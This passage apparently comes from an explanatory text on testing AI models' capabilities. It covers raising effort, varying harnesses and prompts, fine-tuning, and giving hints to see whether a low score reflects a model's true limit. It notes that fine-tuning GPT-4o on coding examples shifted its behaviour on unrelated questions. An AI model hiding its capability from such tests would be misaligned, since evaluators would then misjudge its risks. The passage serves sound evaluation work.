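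Testers can also check whether a model's score keeps improving with more effort. Astra's score in the Standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, a sign that the lower score was not its limit. If a model fails with several harnesses, a range of prompts and some fine-tuning, and gets no closer to succeeding, testers have good reason to think that people with similar resources will fail too. Hints like those that van Adrichem and colleagues used can show whether a model is getting closer even when its score stays at zero.

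How far testers should go depends on who will have the model. People who can use it only through a company's website can change little besides their prompts. If the company releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples was enough to change its behaviour on questions unrelated to code. If a model's weights will be released, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something users will certainly try.
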